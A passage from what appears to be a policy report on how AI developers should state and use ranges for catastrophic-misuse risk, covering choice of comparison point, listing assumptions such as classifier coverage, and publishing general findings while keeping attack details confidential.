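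The developer also has to decide in advance which point in the range to compare with its risk tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 in 1,000, the model is already safe enough at the lower end of the range, but the developer must cut the risk by a further two-thirds if it uses the median, or nine-tenths if it uses the upper end. Without a rule, the developer could use the same published range to justify either releasing the model or withholding it. The buffers that Caputo and colleagues recommend are a reason to choose a point near the upper end, especially in the higher tiers.

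Listing the assumptions behind the range would make it clear when the range needs revision. Participants in the 2026 workshop generally wanted updates after substantive changes, such as a more capable model or a failed assumption, and not just on a schedule. If Anthropic had listed the assumption that its classifiers covered all traffic alongside its February rating for known weapons, readers would have known to doubt that rating as soon as the gap on the contractor platforms became known.

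Some details behind an estimate could help an attacker, so workshop participants supported publishing the general findings and sharing detailed scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies. A developer can publish a range for the overall risk even when it must keep the scenario secret, because the range contains no instructions for an attack.
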